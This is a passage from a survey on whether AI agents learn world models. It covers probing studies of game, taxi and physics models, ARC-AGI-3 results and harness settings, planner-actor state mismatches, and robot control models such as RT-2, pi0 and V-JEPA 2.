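*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent that learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In earlier work, the agent had performed better when given extra time before moving, which suggested that it was planning but didn't prove it.

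The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable parameters, and the probes did far better than ones that received the board itself. Across the whole board, their outputs traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes predicted its eventual actions more accurately.

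The researchers then edited the plans. In 200 specially built levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and normally took the short one. They changed the activity for the short path's squares to "never" and added a direction pointing down the long path. After edits to the last layer, the agent took the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent after random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box along a longer route 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for random edits.

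This is strong evidence that a policy can predict and compare the consequences of its actions without using a separate predictor. It counts against the middle claim, but only for one kind of puzzle. The agent's design also helped it plan, because its memory was a grid that matched the board and it could repeat its computations several times per move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

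### A taxi model's map of Manhattan

The best-known negative result comes from Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper. They trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi journeys through Manhattan, given the origin, the destination and the turns so far. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random wandering. All of them looked excellent on the usual tests:

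| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | ~100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | ~100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last two columns give scores out of 1 on the tests of longer continuations. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 8 per cent. The model trained on random routes did much better, and still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when three quarters of its turns were random detours.

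Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from the journeys produced by the model trained on random routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct journeys, with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, was much more accurate, so they concluded that the model had an incoherent picture of the city.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same model. They could read the taxi's position from the model's activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited the activity to place the taxi somewhere else, the model usually chose the right turn for the new position. A probe could also identify where 89 per cent of the legal turns they tested would lead, at intersections the probe had not seen in training. A separate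 signal gave the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant places.

The model went wrong because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Its codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlapped in a small part of its internal activity. When the taxi was late in a journey but still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training, the code for the correct intersection weakened and codes for other places caused illegal turns. The 2024 comparison had ruled out random mistakes, but not systematic ones like these. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct code, success under detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent, which still left many failures.

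The original conclusion still looks right for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues' street probe was correct for only 24 per cent of turns in one and 12 per cent in the other, and both models almost always failed under detours. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, which probably explains much of the difference. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games passed their consistency tests, while one trained on championship games failed them.

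### Orbits without Newton's force

In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues applied a different test to physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so distance had no effect. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

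In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors.

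When this network could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could use only two, the probes recovered the force better than the orbit's size and shape. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, which are enough to predict its motion with Newton's laws when the sun's pull is fixed.

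The network that fitted ellipses was the better forecaster. But if a collision knocked a planet off course, most of its past positions would lie on an orbit that no longer applied. In the first section's example of the log of cupboard openings, good forecasts likewise did not ensure correct predictions about the effect of an intervention. Nothing disturbed the planets in the training data, so the network could forecast their positions well without learning about forces. Liu and colleagues also relied only on probes, which show that the force could be decoded from the network but not that the network used it.

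### Physics in video generators

Video generators have much more varied training data, which makes it hard to tell whether they have learned a physical law or are imitating similar examples from that data. Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025, first released in 2024) by training their own generators on clips of simple shapes moving in a two-dimensional simulator. The shapes followed laws such as inertia and conservation of energy, and the researchers knew exactly what each generator had been trained on.

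Kang and colleagues report that the generators predicted motion perfectly within the range of the training clips. They got better at new combinations of familiar elements as the researchers scaled up training, but they failed outside the training range. In unfamiliar cases they tended to copy the most similar training clip, judging similarity by colour first, then size, speed and shape. That order is bad for an agent predicting where a ball will go, because the path depends on the ball's speed rather than its colour.

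Commercial generators pose another problem because they also receive a written description. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the prompt mentions it falling, not because the model has represented the scene's dynamics. *LikePhys* (2025) uses pairs of simulated videos that differ only in whether they obey physics, and measures which one a generator assigns a higher likelihood. Its 12 scenarios include colliding balls, hanging cloth and flowing water. Such a test could find physical knowledge that doesn't appear in a generator's own videos, much as a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

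The most recent results are still poor. *Principia* (September 2026), a benchmark, gives video generators images of staged physical set-ups and checks whether the resulting motion keeps the relations that physical laws require, such as two balls dropped together from the same height landing together. The generators produced attractive videos but failed to maintain these relations. Vision-language models were also poor at spotting violations, with most performing near chance and the best being right 67 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore be wary of physics scores that rely on such models as judges.

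*Principia* came out before Genie 4, so its results don't cover that model. They also provide little evidence about whether general agents need world models, because a video generator has no goals. They are more relevant to whether watching is enough to learn physics, which the survey *World Models* treats as an open question.

### State tracking in language models

A failure in a small network trained from scratch on one kind of data may not carry over to a frontier language model. Even within the taxi task, the results depend heavily on network design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that making the networks deeper improved performance substantially, while making them wider hardly helped. Successes may not carry over either, because a board or a street map is far easier to represent completely than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

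Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles in 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on whether it treated equivalent sets of clues the same way. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this test alone can't show whether it recorded the seating wrongly or misused its record.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined the internals of three open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The models read descriptions of objects in boxes and of changes to the boxes' contents, then answered a question about one box. The paper describes its finding as non-incremental tracking, in which the model gathers the relevant facts once the question is clear. A probe of such a model might find only the contents of the box in question, while a probe of a model that kept a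 full record as it read should be able to find every object's location at any point.

A model that works this way may answer correctly without representing the whole situation. It can go back to the text, as Brooks's robots could look at the room again. This approach is efficient for answering questions, but less useful to an agent that can no longer see its earlier observations or must notice a problem nobody has asked about.

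Model size is not the main obstacle to tracking entities, at least in stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track characters and objects, and that language models can do so better than people in naturalistic narratives.

The old worry about powerful probes also applies to decoding a whole story, because a decoder that receives the activity for every sentence could track the facts itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) therefore distinguishes between what a decoder can read from the activity at a single point and what it can assemble across several sentences. Only the former shows that the language model had already combined the facts.

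### Whether sequence prediction is the wrong objective

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, accept that probes have found locations, spatial relations and simple physics inside language models. They object that nothing in the training requires this information to be consistent or to change correctly when something happens. A language model only has to predict the next word, whereas a world model has to represent what each action does. They add that different situations can produce the same text, so more text may not be enough to tell them apart.

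They also argue that a language model's errors build up over many steps, but this assumes that the model never corrects itself. Errors also build up in world models during long rollouts. Bush and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning to reason, revises its own reasoning. Such training rewards good results instead of likely text, so an argument about next-word prediction covers only part of how current language models learn.

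A model may still learn information about the world even if its training doesn't guarantee it. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet it formed an internal representation of the board and used it. Alaswad and colleagues concede that world models, which they favor, can also learn misleading correlations when trained on passive recordings.

One experiment uses FLUX, a new game whose rules are written in ordinary language. The researchers turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79 per cent of their games. Language models playing from text won 11 per cent, and often failed because they made invalid moves or lost track of the game. However, the agents had been trained on this game and always received its exact state. The language models had neither advantage, so the experiment can't show that their training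 objective caused their lower win rate.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) rejects the related view that a system can't truly reason without a world model. It argues that this view confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics and logic have explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without learning through senses and movement. This limits how far an argument about physical dynamics applies to general intelligence, particularly under definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks.

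Training can also change what a sequence model predicts without adding a separate world model. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examines language models trained to write out the new state after every action in a plan. Beckmann and colleagues compared objectives more directly, using two taxi models of the same size trained on random routes, one of which had also learned to predict its own next latent state. The extra objective raised the share of turns whose destination a probe could identify from 82 to 95 per cent, but success under detours rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

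## Tests of general-purpose AI models that must see, plan and act

A probe can show what a network contains, but an agent also has to use its knowledge in unfamiliar settings. The large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take in text and images, reason in words and choose actions, but no part of them is designated as a world model. Testing them in unfamiliar settings is a direct way to find out how well they combine perception, world modelling and agency.

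### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 puzzle games built to test AI models. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo its last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing changes until the player acts.

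A player therefore has to explore, work out rules that predict the effects of its moves, infer the goal and plan a route to it. In LeCun's blueprint, inferring the goal is part of the configurator's role, although in these games a designer has still chosen the goal. The games require much less perception, because the models receive each grid as text and the Foundation intended reasoning to be the hard part.

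The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the player's number of actions and h is roughly the median number among the human testers who finished the level. If h is 20, a player that takes 25 actions scores 64 per cent and one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent. Thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels the first counts for a fifteenth of the total and the last for a third. An agent that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would score 25 per cent. One that matched the human number on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40 per cent.

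The Foundation says that people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the 25 public games, so a score of 100 per cent is well above what a typical person achieves.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

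When the games came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at the human pace earns 6.7 per cent of that game's score, so the models rarely did even that.

Two months later ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported on 160 recorded attempts. The most common failure was that a model noticed what a key did but didn't turn this into a useful rule. In one game Claude Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. In another game it cleared the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory, and got stuck on the second level, which required the right one. GPT-5.5, by contrast, proposed many theories, often borrowed from games such as Tetris and Pong,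 and settled on none of them.

AI coding agents did the first pass of this analysis and people checked it, so the categories are a little rough. But the examples fit the weak claim. These models could read the grid and press the keys, but they failed because they had wrong information about how the game responded to their moves or didn't use the information they had.

Scores then rose very quickly:

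| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures for the standard setup come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the second of which quotes ARC Prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also notes that the 100 per cent required the adapted setup. ARC Prize's main results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09. The table presumably shows each model's best result, since Fable's figure there is far above its standard score.

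The same table suggests that the games measure something that static puzzles don't. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, the solver works out a rule from a few worked examples. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on that test but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent and 5.81 per cent. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in evidence it is given but poor at collecting the evidence itself.

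ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. As it explored, it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used them to track the state and plan its moves. In one game it noted the level, which way a hub was pointing and the lengths of the mechanisms attached to it.

These notes are an explicit world model that Astra wrote during the game, without a separate network trained to produce them. That counts against the middle claim, which requires a separately trained predictor, but gives some support to the intuition behind it, that an agent facing something new does better with a model it can consult. The evidence is incomplete because the models run behind an interface that hides any tools their developers have attached. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued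 for symbolic world models, welcomed the result as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, and called the robustness of this ability the key question.

### What the adapted setup supplied

A language model can only play a game through a harness, the software that passes it each observation, stores its history and carries out its moves. Floridi (2026) notes in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that changing the harness can change the same model's score several-fold.

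OpenAI examined the standard harness after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

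ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it began reporting results both with and without such settings, and it calls the version with them the Provider Adapter.

So the adapted setup did part of the joining by connecting what the model had worked out on earlier turns to what it did next. Discarding the reasoning removes the model's belief about the state but leaves the history. The model could in principle work the belief out again from that history, but it would have to do so on every move. Deleting old moves is worse because it leaves the history incomplete. Sminchisescu makes a similar distinction between a long context, which is a limited collection of supplied observations, and memory, which concerns what an agent keeps once observations have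 left the context.

The adapter added no information about the games, so Astra worked out the rules, the goal and the plan itself. A harness that contains strategies is different, because the people who built it have supplied part of the world model. In the Foundation's early tests, one such harness, built by researchers who had seen three of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

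This comparison is also better evidence for the coordination hypothesis than the puzzle result discussed earlier, where a program that organised GPT-4's attempts also gave it more computation. Here, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the higher-scoring adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both setups solved. Extra reasoning helped much less with the adapter than without it. Going from medium to maximum effort raised Astra's score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, but only from 98.4 to 98.6 per cent in the adapted one. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapted setup still scored 96.7 per cent.

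That last figure doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation, since a model that does hardly any private reasoning has hardly any to retain. Compaction may have mattered more by then. Removing these settings may also disrupt models trained to rely on them, in which case the standard setup understates how well those models could do with notes alone.

Other kinds of memory can work too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an open-weight model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Keeping a list of rejected guesses directly addresses the failure seen in May, when models kept playing by theories the game had already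 contradicted. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

The adapted result seems the fairer measure of whether one system can explore, model and plan. It is closer to how people use these models, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But the system is then the model together with its memory, not the network alone.

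### Pictures that are easy for people

Because ARC-AGI-3 supplies the grid as text, a model could score 100 per cent on it and still see badly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a photograph of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each question is one of a set of four close variants.

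The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently right over repeated tries and across a whole family, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with those questions than with text, probably because reasoning can only use what the model has perceived. If the model's representation of the photograph omits the wisp of steam, thinking longer about the mugs won't recover it.

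An agent has to look many times, so the single-try figure may not be good enough. If each look were right 97 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, 20 looks in a row would all be right only 54 per cent of the time. Looking twice would catch many independent errors, but not those that a model makes every time it sees a certain arrangement.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these results don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful check, because its designers wanted to establish, independently of how models performed, that people could solve the tasks. Its 2,876 questions cover skills such as counting, reading text and following moving objects, and models showed consistent weaknesses there as well.

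*Humanity's First Exam* consists of single questions that require no planning. *StateSight* (2026) is closer to what an agent needs, because the model must reconstruct a spatial arrangement from an image before answering. The researchers attributed the largest group of model errors to misperceiving the image or reconstructing it wrongly, ahead of errors in reasoning. The models struggled with some items that most of the 30 adult participants found easy.

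### One model, two readings of the same picture

Agents for long tasks often use one model as a planner, to set sub-goals, and another as an actor, to choose the moves. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two models disagree about the current state of the environment. The tests used Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the previous section, and MiniGrid, in which an agent follows instructions in small grid worlds.

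At each handover the planner and the actor looked at the same observation. Each filled in the same short form about the state, with fixed fields and a fixed list of possible answers, and neither saw the other's form. A program counted a mismatch if any field differed. In the results below, a single model played both roles:

| Observations | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 26.5% | 41.6% |
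| Text description of the state | 9.6% | 2.5% |

Most, but not all, of the disagreement therefore came from reading pictures. Some of it could have been chance, since a model may give different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues checked this by asking the model the same question repeatedly in each role. With screenshots, Opus 5's answers differed between roles 22.8 percentage points more often than they differed within one role, so the assigned role affected what the model reported seeing.

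Using a single network for planning and acting does not guarantee a shared picture of the world. The planner and actor here had identical weights and received identical images, but they interpreted the images differently. In one Sokoban game, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far to the right, pushed the box twice and made the puzzle unsolvable. Its moves would have been sensible if the box had been in that column.

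Mismatches occurred in 85 per cent of the failed runs that the researchers analysed. This is weaker evidence that mismatches cause failure than it seems, because mismatches are common. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, 93 per cent of runs with five independent handovers would contain at least one mismatch, even if mismatches did no harm.

Their interventions are much more convincing. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, as the actor, sub-goals that were impossible to carry out, and measured how often it handed control back to the planner. It did so 0.4 per cent of the time, but 94.5 per cent of the time when they also told it the relevant facts about the state. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. The model could therefore respond correctly to an obstacle such as a blocked path when it was told about it.

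In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol planned, the related model GPT-5.6 Terra acted, and both received the true state. Mismatches fell from 61.9 to 7.3 per cent, and success rose from 47.2 to 84.1 per cent. Giving both models the true state made them agree and also made them right, so the test can't show whether agreement or accuracy mattered more.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, ConPAct, that uses no outside information. A program compares the two forms, and if they conflict, it pauses the game and shows both roles the disputed fields. They look again, discuss, and revise their reports or plans until they agree or run out of turns. With the same pair of models, success on MiniGrid rose from 38.6 to 54.4 per cent. Part of the gain may come from looking at the picture again, and two roles can agree on something false. The researchers also trained smaller models on examples of such corrections.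 A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 39.7 per cent, compared with 29.1 per cent for the best other training method.

These models' spatial planning was uneven. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 70.9 per cent of the Sokoban levels, which had one or two boxes, and 33.4 per cent of the MiniGrid tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 66.2 and 31.4 per cent. All the models in this study are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better, though the visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* persisted in its successor.

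### Proofs, and what they leave open

The same models do extraordinary work in mathematics, where they don't need to see anything. In November 2026 an AI proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues mention a formalisation of the generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, had by July solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns whether certain networks can always be covered by loops that use every link exactly twice.

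For this kind of work, these results are evidence against the strong claim that an agent must learn its world model through senses and action in the physical world. Proving a theorem of that difficulty requires planning far ahead, judging which steps are promising, and abandoning those that aren't, and the models learned to do this without handling physical objects.

A defender of the strong claim could reply that these systems learned from text by mathematicians who had bodies, and that the spatial intuition in that text came from moving around. That may be true, but it would mean only that somebody has to have had physical experience, not that the agent does. The more serious limit of this evidence is that mathematics is only one part of general intelligence. A system could prove theorems better than anyone alive and still not be an AGI, even on definitions that leave out physical skill,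 if it can't reliably count the mugs in a photograph.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a system that lacks physical experience. The rules are written down, so the system doesn't have to infer them from noisy observations. The written statement contains the whole state of the problem. A proof checker gives exact feedback on every step, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. In March the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and it offers exact feedback on correctness. The Foundation's own games require the player to discover the rules, but they share most of the other features that make mathematics suitable. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended, and does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI.

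A kitchen meets none of these conditions. In Sminchisescu's example, an agent can recognise a door without knowing whether it swings or slides, how its mechanism works, or whether something is blocking it. The agent has to get those facts from its senses, often by trying the handle, and it has nothing like a proof checker to detect when it has misread them. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that current models would often act sensibly if they were given the facts. General models can already write programs that control robots, but even a model that reasons well about doors will write a program that fails if it wrongly assumes the door slides.

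## Robot trials of competing ways to join seeing, predicting and acting

A robot has to turn camera images into motor commands, and engineers disagree about how much it should predict in the process. A vision-language-action model maps images and a written instruction directly to movements. When V-JEPA 2 controls an arm, it tries out movements in a latent model and picks the one with the best predicted result. A world-action model predicts a video of the task together with the movements. A general AI model can also write a control program that calls ready-made vision and motion tools.

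The three learned designs correspond to different parts of the first section's equation, which splits the joint distribution of observations and actions. A vision-language-action model learns the policy, π(a | h, g). V-JEPA 2 learns a forward model, which predicts the result of each action, and uses it to search over actions. Many world-action models predict what success will look like, p(o′ | h, g), and then infer the actions that would produce it, p(a | h, o′, g).

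### Copying demonstrations

Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023 with RT-2. They took a network that could already answer questions about pictures, and trained it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. RT-2 works as follows:

1. The network receives a camera image and an instruction.
2. It outputs eight whole numbers, in the same way as it would output words. One is a signal to stop, three set the hand's movement, three set its rotation, and one sets the gripper.
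3. Software converts each number into a physical quantity. Seven of them run from 0 to 255, so if the hand could move up to 5 cm left or right, 192 would mean about 2.5 cm to the right.
4. The robot moves, takes a new image and starts again, one to three times a second for the largest version.

The researchers ran about 6,000 trials. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same robot recordings. The two performed similarly on familiar tasks. The improvement therefore came from what the larger network had learned from web pages and pictures. When someone asked for an improvised hammer, a version of RT-2 that wrote a short plan before acting chose a rock, much like the agent in LeCun's example. But RT-2 could not make movements that were missing from the robot recordings.

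Later models replaced the whole numbers with a method called flow matching, which the company Physical Intelligence used in its π0 model in 2024. During training, the method blends a demonstrated movement x₁ with random noise ε:

xₛ = (1 − s)ε + s x₁

The value s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network receives the blend and the camera image, and learns to output the direction from noise to movement, x₁ − ε. If the movement is 10 and the noise is 2, the halfway blend is 6 and the correct output is 8. To act, the network starts from fresh noise and takes about ten small steps in the directions it outputs.

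Flow matching helps when there is more than one good way to do something. If some demonstrators reach round a jug on the left and others on the right, a network trained to output the average would send the robot into the jug. Flow matching produces a path on one side or the other, depending on the noise it starts from.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, first writes a short sub-task such as "pick up the plate", then generates a second of arm movements at a time. It learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, mixed with much more data from other robots and the web. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably. As the company increased the number of homes in the training data to about 100, performance approached that of a model trained in the test homes.

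Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, runs a large model in a data centre and a small one on the robot. After further training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task, its success rate averaged 79 per cent on six long tasks such as folding paper and packing a lunch box. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from the same month, also has a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that controls movement. On a real humanoid it succeeded in 76.8 per cent of trials, compared with 46.4 per cent for a standard imitation method trained on the same demonstrations. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the success rates fell to 42.6 and 10.2 per cent.

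These models never output a prediction of what a movement will do. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) object in *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* that nobody can then check which result the policy predicted, or why it chose one movement over a similar one. That is a problem for engineers, but it doesn't show that the policy hasn't learned what its movements will do. The Sokoban agent described earlier had no separate predictor either, and researchers found plans inside it.

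A stronger objection, from *mimic-video* (2025), is that networks pretrained on still pictures and text have to learn the physics of how things move almost entirely from robot recordings, so they need a great many recordings.

### Searching for a movement with V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 learns about motion mostly from video. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, together with the arm's positions.

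The robot plans towards a picture of the goal in roughly the same way as the LeWorldModel agent described earlier. Before each move, it tests 800 possible movements and narrows them down over ten rounds. To pick up an object and put it elsewhere, it needs three goal pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place.

The researchers tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings. Each figure below comes from 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory. The baseline, Octo, is a policy that maps images directly to movements and also received goal pictures.

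| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is an impressive result for so little robot data, but it doesn't show that planning beats imitation. Octo is a much smaller network that was not trained on a million hours of video, and it is far weaker than π0.5 or Gemini Robotics. With 20 attempts per task, differences of 15 points between V-JEPA 2's own scores could also be due to chance.

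A second baseline shows more clearly what latent prediction contributes. The researchers used the same planning method with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator they had trained on the robot recordings. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it tested only a tenth as many candidates. It failed every attempt to pick up the cup and place it, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in eight of ten attempts in the same laboratory.

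V-JEPA 2 was sensitive to the position of the camera. It wasn't given that position, so it had to infer from the image which way was "forward" for the arm, which is difficult when the robot's base is out of view. The error in the inferred direction grew steadily as the researchers moved the camera around the table, and they tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked. If the inferred direction is off by 20 degrees, a 10 cm movement ends about 3.5 cm from its target. The search can choose the best predicted movement and still send the hand the wrong way, so this error in perception looks like an error in planning.

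### Predicting the video and the movement together

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes the two main kinds of robot model by their training. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on pictures and text, then learns only to produce actions. A world-action model starts from a video generator, then learns to predict future images as well as actions.

*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes several ways to combine video prediction and action prediction. Some systems generate the future video and pass it to a second network that infers the actions. Others give the second network only the video model's internal features, or generate video and actions together. Still others use video prediction only as an extra training task.

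Joint training works because a single network can learn all the relations between video and action. *SelfWAM* (2026) describes an earlier model, UWM, that adds separate levels of noise to the future video and the action, and learns to restore both. When the video is pure noise, the network has to predict the action from the present alone, as a policy does. It acts as an inverse model when the video is clean and the action is noisy, and as a forward model when the action is clean and the video is noisy.

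The robot can act without generating a video because the network has learned to produce actions when the future video is missing. Leaving the video out saves time, and the robot still benefits if learning to predict video improved the features that the action part uses.

Runway, a New York company known for video generation, released Praxis-1, a world-action model with 27 billion parameters, in November 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports 46.2 per cent success over 1,200 episodes of RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, compared with 28.0 per cent for π0.5. FLUX 3 Action, the nearest rival among world-action models, scored 42.9 per cent. If the episodes are independent, chance could easily explain the 3.3-point lead over FLUX 3 Action but not the 18-point lead over π0.5.

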